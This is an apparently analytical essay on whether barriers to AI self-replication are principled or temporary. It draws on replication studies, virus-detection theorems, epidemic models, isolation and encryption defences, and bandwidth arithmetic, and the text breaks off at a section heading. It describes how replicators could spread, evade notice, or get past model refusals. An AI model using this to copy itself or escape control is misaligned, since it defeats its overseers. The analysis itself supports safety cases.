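# Whether the barriers to AI self-propagation are principled or temporary

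## What self-propagation requires, and what makes a barrier principled

AI self-propagation is the spread of an AI system from machine to machine without human help, where each working copy can make further copies. Ordinary computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, have spread this way since the 1980s. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, long seemed unlikely to do so because the models were enormous, made too many mistakes and mostly ran in a few companies' datacenters. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices. Whether they are right depends partly on measurement, and partly on which obstacles would remain if models got better and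 hardware got cheaper, and which come only from current model sizes and practices.

### What there is to copy

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference. The computer uses the weights and the user's text to work out the next token (a word or piece of a word), adds that token to the text, and repeats. Inference doesn't change the weights or require anything from the company that trained the model, so anyone who has the file can run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files for their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish their files for anyone to download, so a system that spreads one of these open-weight models doesn't need to steal the weights.

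A model's file size is roughly the number of weights times the bits used to store each one. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, discusses a model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, which takes up 1 terabyte (TB). Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with a billion weights at 4 bits each, a file of 768 megabytes, on a small home computer. The model also tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist, which suggests that a model of that size would be unreliable on longer tasks.

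Mixture-of-experts models reduce calculation differently, by using only part of their weights for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has about 26 billion weights but calculates with roughly 4 billion at a time. All the weights must still be stored, because the next token may need a different part, and at 4 bits each they fill about 13 gigabytes (GB). That is too much for any one of the TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman bought, which had 1 to 4 GB of memory each, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study from Centrum.cz.

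A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe how this works in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of permitted kinds of action. The model writes out its next action, and the harness carries it out on a computer and adds the result to the text the model sees at the next step. The model and harness together make an agent, and the whole agent would have to copy itself.

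### The replication chain

Every replicator has to get through the same six steps.

1. Reach a machine. Some path must lead from the existing copy to the new computer, usually over a network.
2. Gain the right to run code there. Owners normally grant this through accounts and passwords, though a flaw or a careless setting can grant it to a stranger.
3. Get the model, or a connection to one. The weights can travel with the copy or come from a public download site, or the copy can call a model that runs elsewhere.
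4. Run it. The new machine needs enough memory and processing power for whatever runs locally, and software that suits its hardware.
5. Stay. The copy has to survive restarts, and the owner's attention, for long enough to be of use.
6. Repeat. The new copy must be able to do all of this itself.

The sixth step is easy to overlook. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* pointed out that in Zhou and Freeman's most complete test, the very large model that did the work ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Each device ended up running a model, but not a copy of the one that had installed it.

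*RepliBench*, a 2025 test suite from the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead divides the process into four requirements: obtaining the weights, getting onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of it. The institute derived these using a version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the events that must occur for it to happen. Two of the requirements do not apply to every replicator. One built on an open-weight model need not extract weights from a server, and one that seizes its machines need not pay for them, so the six steps are closer to a bare minimum.

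Self-propagation requires every step, so a barrier at any one of them is enough to prevent it, provided there is no way around that barrier. For example, even a perfect barrier to stealing a company's weights would not stop a replicator that uses published ones. A high failure rate does not necessarily prevent self-propagation either, because growth depends on the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it (its reproduction number). A copy that succeeds on one machine in fifty can still multiply if it lasts long enough to try two hundred, because it would make four new copies on average.

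### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Much of the literature uses a broader term, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), which comes from a report by Kinniment and colleagues. ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center and now a separate organisation called METR, published the report in July 2023. A system capable of ARA can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another. Self-propagation requires the ability to install weights and a harness on new systems, and usually some ability to recognise and replace a failed strategy. It does not require self-improvement or an income.

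The definition deliberately allows a system to meet the ARA threshold without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after someone else had leaked or stolen the weights. This separates escaping from spreading afterward, and for open-weight models only spreading remains a question.

The term has never had one fixed meaning. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that Anthropic's variant put more weight on offensive abilities, such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a member of the ARC Evals team proposed a concrete danger threshold, but called it a rough attempt and not an official definition.

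### Two kinds of replicator, and the ordinary worm

An ordinary worm carries fixed instructions. Its writers choose a set of software flaws in advance, and it works only on machines that have one of them, so patching those flaws has been enough to stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "encoded logic". An agent can instead work out an approach for each machine it meets and revise it after a failure, which the paper calls "generated logic". Patching one flaw then closes only one of several routes the agent could take.

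AI replicators fall into two types, depending on whether they copy the model itself. A weight-carrying replicator runs its own copy of the model on the machines it reaches. A hosted-model replicator copies only its harness and instructions, and calls a model that someone else runs.

| | Ordinary worm | Weight-carrying replicator | Hosted-model replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must arrive on the new machine | A small fixed program | Harness and weights, from under 1 GB to over 1 TB | Harness and instructions; the part unique to the agent can be about 50 KB |
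| Where the model runs | There is none | On the machines it has reached | On someone else's servers |
| Unfamiliar machine | Fails unless its writers foresaw it | Can attempt a new approach | Can attempt a new approach while the model's host answers |
| Who could cut it off from one place | Nobody, though one set of patches can halt it | Nobody | The model's host |

The 50 KB figure comes from *Personality self-replicators*, which describes agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. A few text files make one such agent different from another, and everything else is free to download. Even with a history and a to-do list added, the post estimates that the files are at most about a millionth the size of a large model's weights. An agent this small depends on outside companies. A hosting company can shut down its server, a payment firm can cut off its money, and the company that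 runs the model can refuse to answer. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's view of the same type, a replicator that pays for its model with stolen credentials, which someone can cancel.

Guan and colleagues built a worm of the weight-carrying type. They write that refusals of service and rate limits by AI companies are irrelevant to this type. The worm ran an open-weight model on captured machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip large models usually run on, and its copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. Most of the copies held no weights, but the population as a whole relied on no outside provider, so it belongs with the weight-carriers.

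A barrier can change type. The agents in *Personality self-replicators* can switch to any model from any provider, including an open-weight one. One company's refusal to serve such an agent stops it only if every other host of a good enough model also refuses.

### Principled, conditional and temporary barriers

A principled barrier follows from logic, mathematics or physics, so it holds whatever the hardware, model or defender. For example, heating a litre of water from 20°C to boiling takes at least about 335 kilojoules. A more efficient kettle wastes less energy and a more powerful one heats the water faster, but neither can reduce that minimum.

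A conditional barrier is certain to hold as long as a stated condition is met. A raised drawbridge stops every car, but only while someone keeps it raised. The usual example in computing is a well-encrypted file, which stays unreadable as long as the key stays secret.

A barrier is temporary if it depends on the current value of something that can change. For example, a holiday video may be too big to email this year. The obstacle is real, but it depends only on the file's size and the attachment limit, and either can change.

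A barrier is temporary if a tenfold change in the quantity it depends on, in the direction that helps the replicator, would remove it. For example, raising the attachment limit tenfold lets the video through. Ten is a rule of thumb, large enough that a measurement error or one year's progress does not decide the answer. A barrier may survive the change because the quantity is irrelevant to it, as with the power of the kettle, or only because the margin was wide. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Zhou and Freeman's replication test without another model's help, takes up more than 1 TB, while their TV boxes have at most 4 GB of memory. That barrier is still temporary, because a gap of more than 250 times would survive one tenfold change but not three.

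The harder part is often identifying the quantity a barrier depends on. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports an objection by the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly that sending 100 GB across a company network for every newly captured machine would create enough noise for someone to notice. This barrier depends on the size of the smallest model that can complete a replication chain, and on how closely the network's owner watches the traffic. File size alone is not enough, because files a hundred times smaller already exist, but Saxton's model, which is one of them, could not run a chain. Sending 10 GB would still stand out on a quiet office network but might go unnoticed on a busy one. So the barrier is temporary, and it will fall on some networks long before others.

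Earlier researchers dismissed models small enough to run on a single GPU as too weak to replicate. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough and mainly lack information, which a good harness can supply. If so, the barrier depended on both the model and the harness, and a harness can improve in weeks without a new model. Kinniment and colleagues had already warned that testing a model in one agent does not show the limit of what it could do in a better one.

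More attempts don't get past a conditional barrier while its condition holds, but a brief lapse lets through whoever is trying at the time. The question is therefore who maintains the condition and how often they fail. On a single computer the condition either holds or it doesn't, but across millions of computers with different owners it holds on a proportion that can change. Centrum.cz notes, for example, that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with a maintenance port already open. The same protection can be close to certain for one careful organisation but only partial across the internet.

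### What the labels leave open

A principled barrier can be weak, and a temporary one can be useful for decades. No signal travels faster than light, so no copy can reach the far side of the Earth in less than about 67 milliseconds. That limit is permanent, but it will not hinder a self-replicating AI. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key, and critics said at the time that a fast enough machine could try every key. Volunteers first did so publicly in 1997. The cost of computing alone had kept the public from breaking the cipher this way for twenty years.

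The ability to spread is also separate from the inclination to do so. Kinniment and colleagues tested only ability. When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, which happened ten times in one run of more than a hundred actions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a replicator that a person releases on purpose, where the person supplies the goal, from an AI system that spreads on its own initiative. The second must also have some reason to spread, and the paper counts further barriers to it. The barriers at issue here are those common to both cases. A trained refusal is a weak substitute for them, at least in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusal away.

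Classifying barriers as principled, conditional or temporary matters most for safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer or regulator concludes that a system is safe enough to use. One common form argues that the system is unable to do the harmful thing, whatever its intentions. The AI Security Institute offers RepliBench as evidence for such arguments. A model that fails some of its component tasks probably cannot replicate, though a model that passes them all may still fail at the whole. An inability argument holds only as long as the barrier it relies on. If the barrier is principled, the argument needs no review. If it is conditional, somebody has to check that the condition still holds, for example that a key is still secret. If it is temporary, the argument will eventually fail, and knowing when matters more than usual here because a spreading population of copies would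 be hard to recall.

Kinniment and colleagues judged their 2023 agents to be far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They declined to extend that judgment to a next generation of models with, for example, a hundred times the effective computing power, unless someone tested those models during training.

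## What theory proves about copying, detection and spread

### Copying

If mathematics ruled out a machine that copies itself, nobody would need to retest each new AI model for that ability. In lectures he gave in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that living things reproduce, and that over many generations their descendants have become more elaborate. He set this against a plausible argument that no machine can build its equal. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as the rules for building it, so the builder should always be the more complicated of the two.

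He resolved the conflict by designing a machine, which he asked his listeners to imagine floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, such as rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and tools that join or cut. The machine picks up parts and assembles them. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes the machine's three units. The building unit reads a tape that holds the coded design of a machine and builds that machine. The copying unit duplicates the tape, and the control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape holds the design of the whole three-unit machine, the result is a second machine with its own copy of the tape. This second machine can then reproduce in the same way.

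The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a further description, and so on without end. The building unit follows the tape as instructions, while the copying unit duplicates it as a string of marks without interpreting it. The same idea works in plain English. Suppose someone hands a clerk this order:

Write out the following phrase, then write it again inside quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again inside quotation marks:"

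The clerk writes the phrase once without quotation marks and once with them. The page now holds an exact copy of the original order. The words outside the quotation marks serve as the building unit, and those inside serve as the tape. In most programming languages, programmers have used this method to write programs that print their own text.

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem, in the 1930s. He showed that for any procedure a computer can carry out on the text of a program, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. The procedure might be printing the text, counting its letters or sending it to another computer. Jean-Yves Marion, a computer scientist who studies viruses, places this theorem at the core of the study of self-reproducing machines.

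An AI agent doesn't need Kleene's construction to copy itself, because its weights are stored in a file and any operating system can copy a file. The computer copies the weights as plain bytes, so the model doesn't need to know what they are. Fred Cohen, who did the first formal work on viruses, notes in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that any user of a general-purpose computer who can read information can also copy it.

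Von Neumann thought that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts could only make machines simpler than itself, and he guessed that the minimum was in the millions. This limit is not a principled barrier to small self-copying programs, since some of the viruses in Cohen's experiments took up less than 4,000 bytes. Von Neumann's machine had to assemble its offspring from girders and muscles, whereas a virus only has to copy text on a finished computer. His limit also concerned machines whose descendants can grow more complex. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he considered bare self-replication trivial, since crystals do it.

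Self-propagation is therefore logically possible, but it is not guaranteed, because von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply of parts. For an AI replicator, the parts are computers that have enough memory and that it can get permission to run on.

### Detection

Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can recognise every virus before it runs. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

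1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. It examines the text of any program, always finishes, and outputs "virus" if the program would spread and "clean" if it would not.
2. Write a new program, P, which runs the detector on P's own text. If the output is "virus", P stops. If the output is "clean", P spreads.
3. If the detector outputs "virus", P stops without spreading. P is therefore not a virus, and the detector is wrong.
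4. If the detector outputs "clean", P spreads. P is therefore a virus, and the detector is wrong again.
5. Those are the only two outputs, so the detector is wrong about P in every case, which contradicts the supposition that it was perfect.

Improving the detector doesn't help, because the improved version has its own P. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a virus is attached to the end of a program so that it runs only if the program stops, a perfect virus detector would reveal whether the program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. (The original program might itself be a virus, so Evans redirects everything it writes into temporary files.) He adds that Henry Rice's theorem extends the result to practically any question about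 what a program will do. The result also applies to an AI agent that can run its own programs on a computer, so no general test can determine without error whether an arbitrary agent will copy itself.

Cohen wrote that although no detector catches every virus, some detection scheme can catch any particular virus, so defenders who had captured a sample could write a detector for it. *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, by David Chess and Steve White of IBM, showed that even this is impossible for some viruses if the detector may never make a mistake. The paper describes a virus that takes many forms, each of which runs a check before it spreads. The check can be any program, so for any detector, one possible form uses that same detector as its check, and Cohen's contradiction follows. Every detector is therefore wrong about this one virus, whereas Cohen had shown only that every detector is wrong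 about some virus. The result holds even if a detector is allowed to mistake other viruses for this one.

These theorems limit virus detection much less in practice than they seem to. P is constructed only to contradict its detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* points out that no user would object if antivirus software reported a virus in a program that differs from a working virus only in this contrived way. Users want a detector that catches the viable forms of a virus and rarely raises a false alarm about the innocent programs on real computers, and no theorem rules that out. A detector can avoid every miss by always outputting "virus", or every false alarm by always outputting "clean". The theorems only rule out avoiding both, so vendors trade one kind of error against the other.

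Defenders can also ask an easier question than whether a program is a virus. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, instead assess the security risk of running the program, and show that a computer can always do this for a large class of program behaviours.

The proofs also assume unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a defender could simulate a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. Evans gives the example of a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2 to the power 131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (His essay says 81 digits, but this arithmetic slip doesn't affect the conclusion.) Nobody could ever run that simulation, so defenders can't use finite memory to get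 around the theorem in practice.

Watching a program while it runs helps more, because a monitor that blocks a forbidden action when it starts doesn't have to predict anything. Cohen argued that precise detection by behaviour is also impossible, while Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that intervenes could not be perfect. They seem to disagree because they have different tasks in mind. Cohen wanted to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same operation. For example, a compiler, the software that turns programmers' text into a runnable program, fits his definition of a virus when it compiles its own next version. Evans assumes that someone has already defined the forbidden behaviour, and accepts that defining it is the hard part.

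The same difficulty applies to AI replication. Administrators and automated tools routinely copy model files between servers. Whether a copy is legitimate depends on what the owner authorised, which often can't be determined from the program or the file. A monitor that sees all the traffic and can recognise model files can perfectly enforce a rule such as "no model file leaves this network", but it will also block an administrator who has a good reason to send one.

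Undecidability is a problem for attackers too. In 1984, Cohen discussed a sabotaged compiler that inserts a back door whenever it recognises that it is compiling the password-checking program. He suggested that defenders write a new password program so different from the old one that the "best AI program of the day" could not recognise the two as equivalent in the time available. This defence is a temporary barrier because it weakens as AI programs improve.

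He also saw that finding a virus isn't enough to get rid of it. If a system keeps running during the clean-up, infected programs can reinfect newly cleaned ones, so the clean-up generally has to outpace the virus. Success then depends on the rates of cleaning and infection, and a detector with a known error rate can be good enough for that.

### Spread

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses in 1991. In their model, summarised in *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), each infected machine has some chance each day of infecting another (the birth rate) and some chance of having its infection found and removed (the death rate).

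Call the birth rate b, the average number of new working copies that each copy makes per day, and the death rate d, the share of copies that defenders remove per day. If defenders remove a twentieth of the copies each day, a copy lasts 20 days on average, so the average life is 1/d. A copy that makes b new copies a day for 1/d days makes b/d copies in total. That is the reproduction number:

R = b/d

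If R is above 1, each copy more than replaces itself and the population can grow. If R is below 1, the population dies out. While targets remain plentiful, a growing population increases by a fraction b − d per day and doubles every 0.69/(b − d) days, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Suppose each copy makes two attempts a day to install itself elsewhere and succeeds 5% of the time. Then b is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If a copy lasts 20 days, d is 0.05, R is 2, and the population doubles about every 14 days. Growing from one copy to a million would take about 20 doublings, or nine months. If defenders shorten the average life to 8 days, d rises to 0.125, R falls to 0.8, and the population dies out. A single copy would then lead to only four more on average. The table varies this example but keeps two attempts a day.

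| Success rate | Average life of a copy | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 2 | Doubles every 14 days |
| 5% | 10 days | 1 | No growth or decline on average |
| 5% | 8 days | 0.8 | Halves every 28 days |
| 50% | 8 days | 8 | Doubles every 19 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 0.5 | Halves every 17 hours |

These inputs are illustrative, and only the record of past outbreaks can supply realistic removal rates. But the table shows why a threshold at R = 1 is not a principled barrier to AI replication. A population with R below 1 provably dies out, but R depends on how often attempts succeed and how long copies last. A tenfold rise in the success rate turns an R of 0.8 into an R of 8, and defenders would then have to remove copies within one day on average, instead of ten, to bring R below 1.

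Even with R above 1, an outbreak can die out early by chance. In the simplest version of the model, a single copy's line dies out with probability 1/R, which is one half when R is 2. Starting ten separate copies would then reduce the chance that all their lines die out to about one in a thousand.

Growth also slows once many machines already have a copy, because copying to them again achieves nothing. If cleaned machines can be reinfected, the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2. White and colleagues simulated 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, and the infection rose and then levelled off, as the model predicts. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the infection reached a few machines and vanished.

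The model fits part of the record. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reported that only a small fraction of the viruses known at the time had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below the threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than the formula predicts. The paper attributed this to people swapping disks and programs mostly within a small circle, so that a virus kept reaching machines that already had it. A replicator that can contact any exposed machine on the internet does not have that limit, so its early growth should be closer to the formula.

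#### Networks with a few highly connected machines

The simple model also assumes that every machine has about the same number of connections. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains had typical lifetimes of between six and fourteen months, although antivirus software that could remove them usually appeared within days or weeks. Successful viruses persisted for a long time on a tiny fraction of computers. In the simple model that happens only if R is barely above 1, and it was unlikely that they all had such an R by chance. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought that the model failed to match the data because it assumed similar numbers of connections.

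They turned to scale-free networks, in which most machines have few connections and a few hubs have very many. They simulated infections on networks of up to 8.5 million machines, with an average of six connections each, and found no threshold. An infection could persist however low its spreading rate λ, which they defined as the infection rate along each connection divided by the cure rate. When λ is low, their formula puts the infected share at about 2e^(−1/(3λ)).

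If every machine had exactly six connections, an infection with λ below about 0.17 would die out. For the scale-free network, the formula still gives an infected share of about 0.25% at λ = 0.05, so the infection persists at a low level, as real viruses did.

The hubs cause this, because they catch and pass on infections more often than other machines. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* gives the threshold as the average number of connections divided by the average of the squared number of connections. In a network of 100,000 machines where 99% have 4 connections and 1% have 200, the average is just under 6 and the average square is about 416. The threshold is therefore about 0.014, roughly a twelfth of what the simple model gives for the same average.

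The threshold vanishes altogether only in an infinitely large network. At λ = 0.02 the formula gives an infected share of about one machine in nine million, which is less than one machine in the largest network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, explains that a finite network has a largest hub and therefore a threshold above zero. The review also warns against ignoring hubs in finite networks, since the simple model, which ignores them, can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

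Others argued that the number of connections alone doesn't determine whether a network has a threshold. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks*, constructed scale-free networks that do have one, because of the way their machines link together. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, derived the threshold for any network from its adjacency matrix, the table that records which machines connect to which. In their model the threshold is one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast the number of possible routes multiplies with each further step through the network. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie (2006), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, found that when cleaned machines become immune, a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate is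 larger than this eigenvalue.

Van Mieghem and colleagues also point out that every infection on a finite network eventually dies out if cleaned machines can only catch it from other infected ones. There is always some small chance that defenders clean every infected machine before any infects another, and after that nothing can restart the spread. But in a large, well-connected network above the threshold, this takes so long to happen that the barrier, though principled, gives no practical protection.

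For AI replicators, the danger from hubs depends on what limits the number of attempts. In the network models, an infected hub with 200 connections can attack along all of them at once. A copy that manages only two attempts a day, because it has to work out an approach to each target, gains little from having 200 connections instead of 20. Hubs can also make replicators easier to stop. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, copies on weak devices depended on captured machines with graphics processors, so cleaning one of those machines could disable many copies.

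R also assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time. That fits a weight-carrying replicator fairly well, but every copy of a hosted-model replicator may depend on the same company. That company could stop them all on the same day with one decision, even if R had been 10 the day before. The average removal rate up to that day would not have predicted this.

### What defenders can guarantee

Cohen's 1987 paper identified three properties that together let a virus spread without limit: users share information, sharing is transitive (anything that can pass from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol can pass from Alice to Carol), and the recipient's computer can interpret information as a program. If any one of these is completely removed, the virus cannot spread everywhere.

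Cohen noted that a system that can only display files cannot become infected, however many messages it receives. He thought this restriction might be practical for electronic mail if the mail system stayed separate from everything else. An AI agent that reads mail and acts on it removes that protection, because ordinary text can then change what the computer does.

#### Physical disconnection

The simplest way to guarantee that no copy passes between two machines is to let no information pass between them. Cohen called this isolationism and concluded that it was the only policy then known to be provably safe.

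The guarantee depends on nothing crossing the gap by any route, and unplugging a network cable closes only one. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread around the world in the late 1980s on floppy disks that people carried between machines. For a disconnected AI system, the routes include maintenance laptops, software updates, storage drives, wireless hardware that somebody forgot to remove, and staff who could be persuaded to carry a file out.

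Cohen also thought isolation unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. He considered weaker forms of isolation, including two rules from military computing. One stops secret information from flowing down to less trusted users, and the other stops unreliable information from flowing up to more trusted programs. If the two rules use the same levels, nothing can pass between levels, so nobody can write a program for everyone to use. Dividing users into compartments works better, but in the systems Cohen knew, some users had access to several compartments, and a virus could spread between compartments through those users. Isolation is also a problem for an AI company, because it earns money by letting its model's output leave its own systems.

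#### Formally verified isolation

Software can also separate programs that share a computer. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which memory and devices each program may use, so a mistake in the kernel can give one program access to another's memory or devices. Testing can reveal such mistakes but cannot show that none remain. In 2009 a team in Australia published a computer-checked mathematical proof that the C code of seL4, a kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, does exactly what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel, with suitable settings, stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

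This doesn't conflict with the theorems about detection. Turing and Rice ruled out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove properties of a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. The kernel also doesn't need to detect replicators, because it applies the same limits to every program.

The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its mathematical model does, that the startup code sets up the computer correctly, and that the permissions are the ones the owner intended. In 2018, security researchers showed with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws that common processors leaked information through the timing of their operations, a kind of leak that the seL4 proofs do not cover. Cohen made the broader point in 1987 that provably correct protection depends on a security policy that is effective against the attack. If a replicator uses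 a stolen password, the kernel treats it as the authorised user and lets it copy whatever that user may copy, even though the proof still holds.

#### Encrypted weights and keys held in hardware

A company can encrypt its stored weights and keep the key inside a chip that releases it only to approved software, or never releases it. Anyone who copies only the encrypted file gets useless data. Modern ciphers commonly use 256-bit keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need around 10^51 years to find the right one. A computer ten times faster would still need around 10^50 years, so a tenfold speedup would not make the search practical.

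Cohen's result is a theorem, but nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut that avoids trying every key. People trust these ciphers because experts have looked for a shortcut for decades without success.

The condition most likely to fail is that neither the key nor the decrypted weights leak. A model ordinarily has to run on decrypted weights, and whatever can read the weights can copy them. Some processors have protected areas meant to confine the weights, but in 2018 researchers used a flaw they called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's. Fully homomorphic encryption would remove this exposure by letting a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. It is currently far too slow for large models, but that obstacle is temporary.

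Encryption protects only weights that are still secret, so it does nothing against a replicator that uses a published model or calls a hosted one.

#### Partial protection

All three guarantees apply to individual machines, and their effect on a spreading population can be calculated through R. If a replicator picks targets at random and a share p of them have protection that holds, R falls to R(1 − p), and spread stops when p exceeds 1 − 1/R. An outbreak with an R of 2 stops once more than half of the targets are protected, while one with an R of 20 requires more than 95%. This assumes that the replicator wastes attempts on protected machines. If it can easily recognise and skip them, protecting half of the machines leaves early growth almost unchanged and mainly halves the number it can eventually reach.

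## The physical cost of copying and running a model

The formula R = b/d takes the birth rate b as given, but for a replicator that carries its own weights, b depends partly on physical limits. Sending the weights to a new machine takes time, and the new machine can run them only at a limited speed. Both limits depend mainly on the size of the model, so they can mostly be worked out with simple arithmetic.

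### Copying the file

The size of a model file in bytes is

size = parameters × bits per weight / 8

The number of parameters is the number of weights, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The time needed to send the file is

time = size / bandwidth

A model with 9 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 36 billion bits, or 4.5 GB. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which is ordinary for an office or a good home line, takes 360 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for larger models, and for a line one tenth as fast.

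| Parameters | File at 4 bits | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 81 minutes | 14 hours |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

Many home connections download much faster than they upload, so the last column is often closer to what a copy on a household device could manage.

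These transfer times slow a replicator down but rarely stop it. If each copy sends the whole file itself, to one machine at a time, R can't be higher than the copy's lifetime divided by the transfer time. With the 20-day lifetime from the earlier example, this ceiling is about 4 even for the trillion-weight model on the slow line. Failed attempts to get into a machine hardly lower the ceiling, because the replicator sends the file only after it has gained access. Transfer time alone pushes R below 1 only if defenders remove copies faster than the copies can send one file.

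This ceiling doesn't apply if each new machine downloads a published model for itself.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that any channel with a given range of frequencies and level of noise has a maximum data rate. This physical limit is principled, but it is far above the speed of an office line. A single optical fibre can carry more than 10 terabits per second, enough to move 500 GB in less than half a second. The transfers in the table take hours because people use slower connections.

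### Running the model

The new machine needs enough memory to hold the weights, plus some for its operating system and for the text the model is working on. It also needs to read the weights quickly. To produce one token, the processor has to calculate with every weight that the model uses for that token, and it must first fetch those weights from memory. Memory can deliver only so many bytes per second, a figure known as its bandwidth. This gives a ceiling on speed:

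tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A recent desktop computer can read about 90 GB per second from its main memory. If a 4.5 GB model uses all its weights for every token, the desktop can produce at most 20 tokens per second, however fast its processor is. Nvidia's A100, a datacenter GPU, reads about 2,000 GB per second, which raises the limit to about 440 tokens per second. This difference in memory speed is the main reason people run large models on GPUs.

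The ceiling assumes that each pass through the weights produces one token. Some software uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead and has the large model check them all in one pass, which often makes the output two or three times faster. A machine can also work on several texts in the same pass, which increases its total output but doesn't speed up any one of them.

Mixture-of-experts models have a higher maximum speed because they read only part of their weights for each token. The table assumes 4 bits per weight and a memory bandwidth of 90 GB per second. The trillion-weight model is hypothetical and uses 32 billion weights per token.

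| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, all used | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 20 |
| 26 billion, 4 billion used | 13 GB | 2 GB | 45 |
| 122 billion, 10 billion used | 61 GB | 5 GB | 18 |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion used | 500 GB | 16 GB | 6 |

The 26-billion model could run more than twice as fast as the 9-billion one, but it needs almost three times the memory. The largest model needs 500 GB, far more than an ordinary desktop has, so the ceiling of 6 for that model is only theoretical.

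A model that doesn't fit in memory can still run if the computer reads the weights from disk for each token, but a fast disk delivers perhaps 3 GB per second. At that rate the 122-billion-parameter model would produce a token about every 1.7 seconds, which is about 30 times slower than running it from memory on the same machine. The slowdown would be much greater on a cheap device with slow storage.

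Generation speed affects whether a model can spread, because an agent has to write a lot of text for each task. Suppose that each attempt to spread takes 50,000 tokens and 5% of attempts succeed. At 20 tokens per second, a copy can make about 35 attempts a day, and R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, rises above 1 if copies last longer than 14 hours. At 1 token per second, a copy makes fewer than two attempts a day and has to last almost 12 days for R to reach 1. Real devices can be slower still. Zhou and Freeman got 0.39 tokens per second from a model split across 15 TV boxes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026).

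### Whether there is a minimum size

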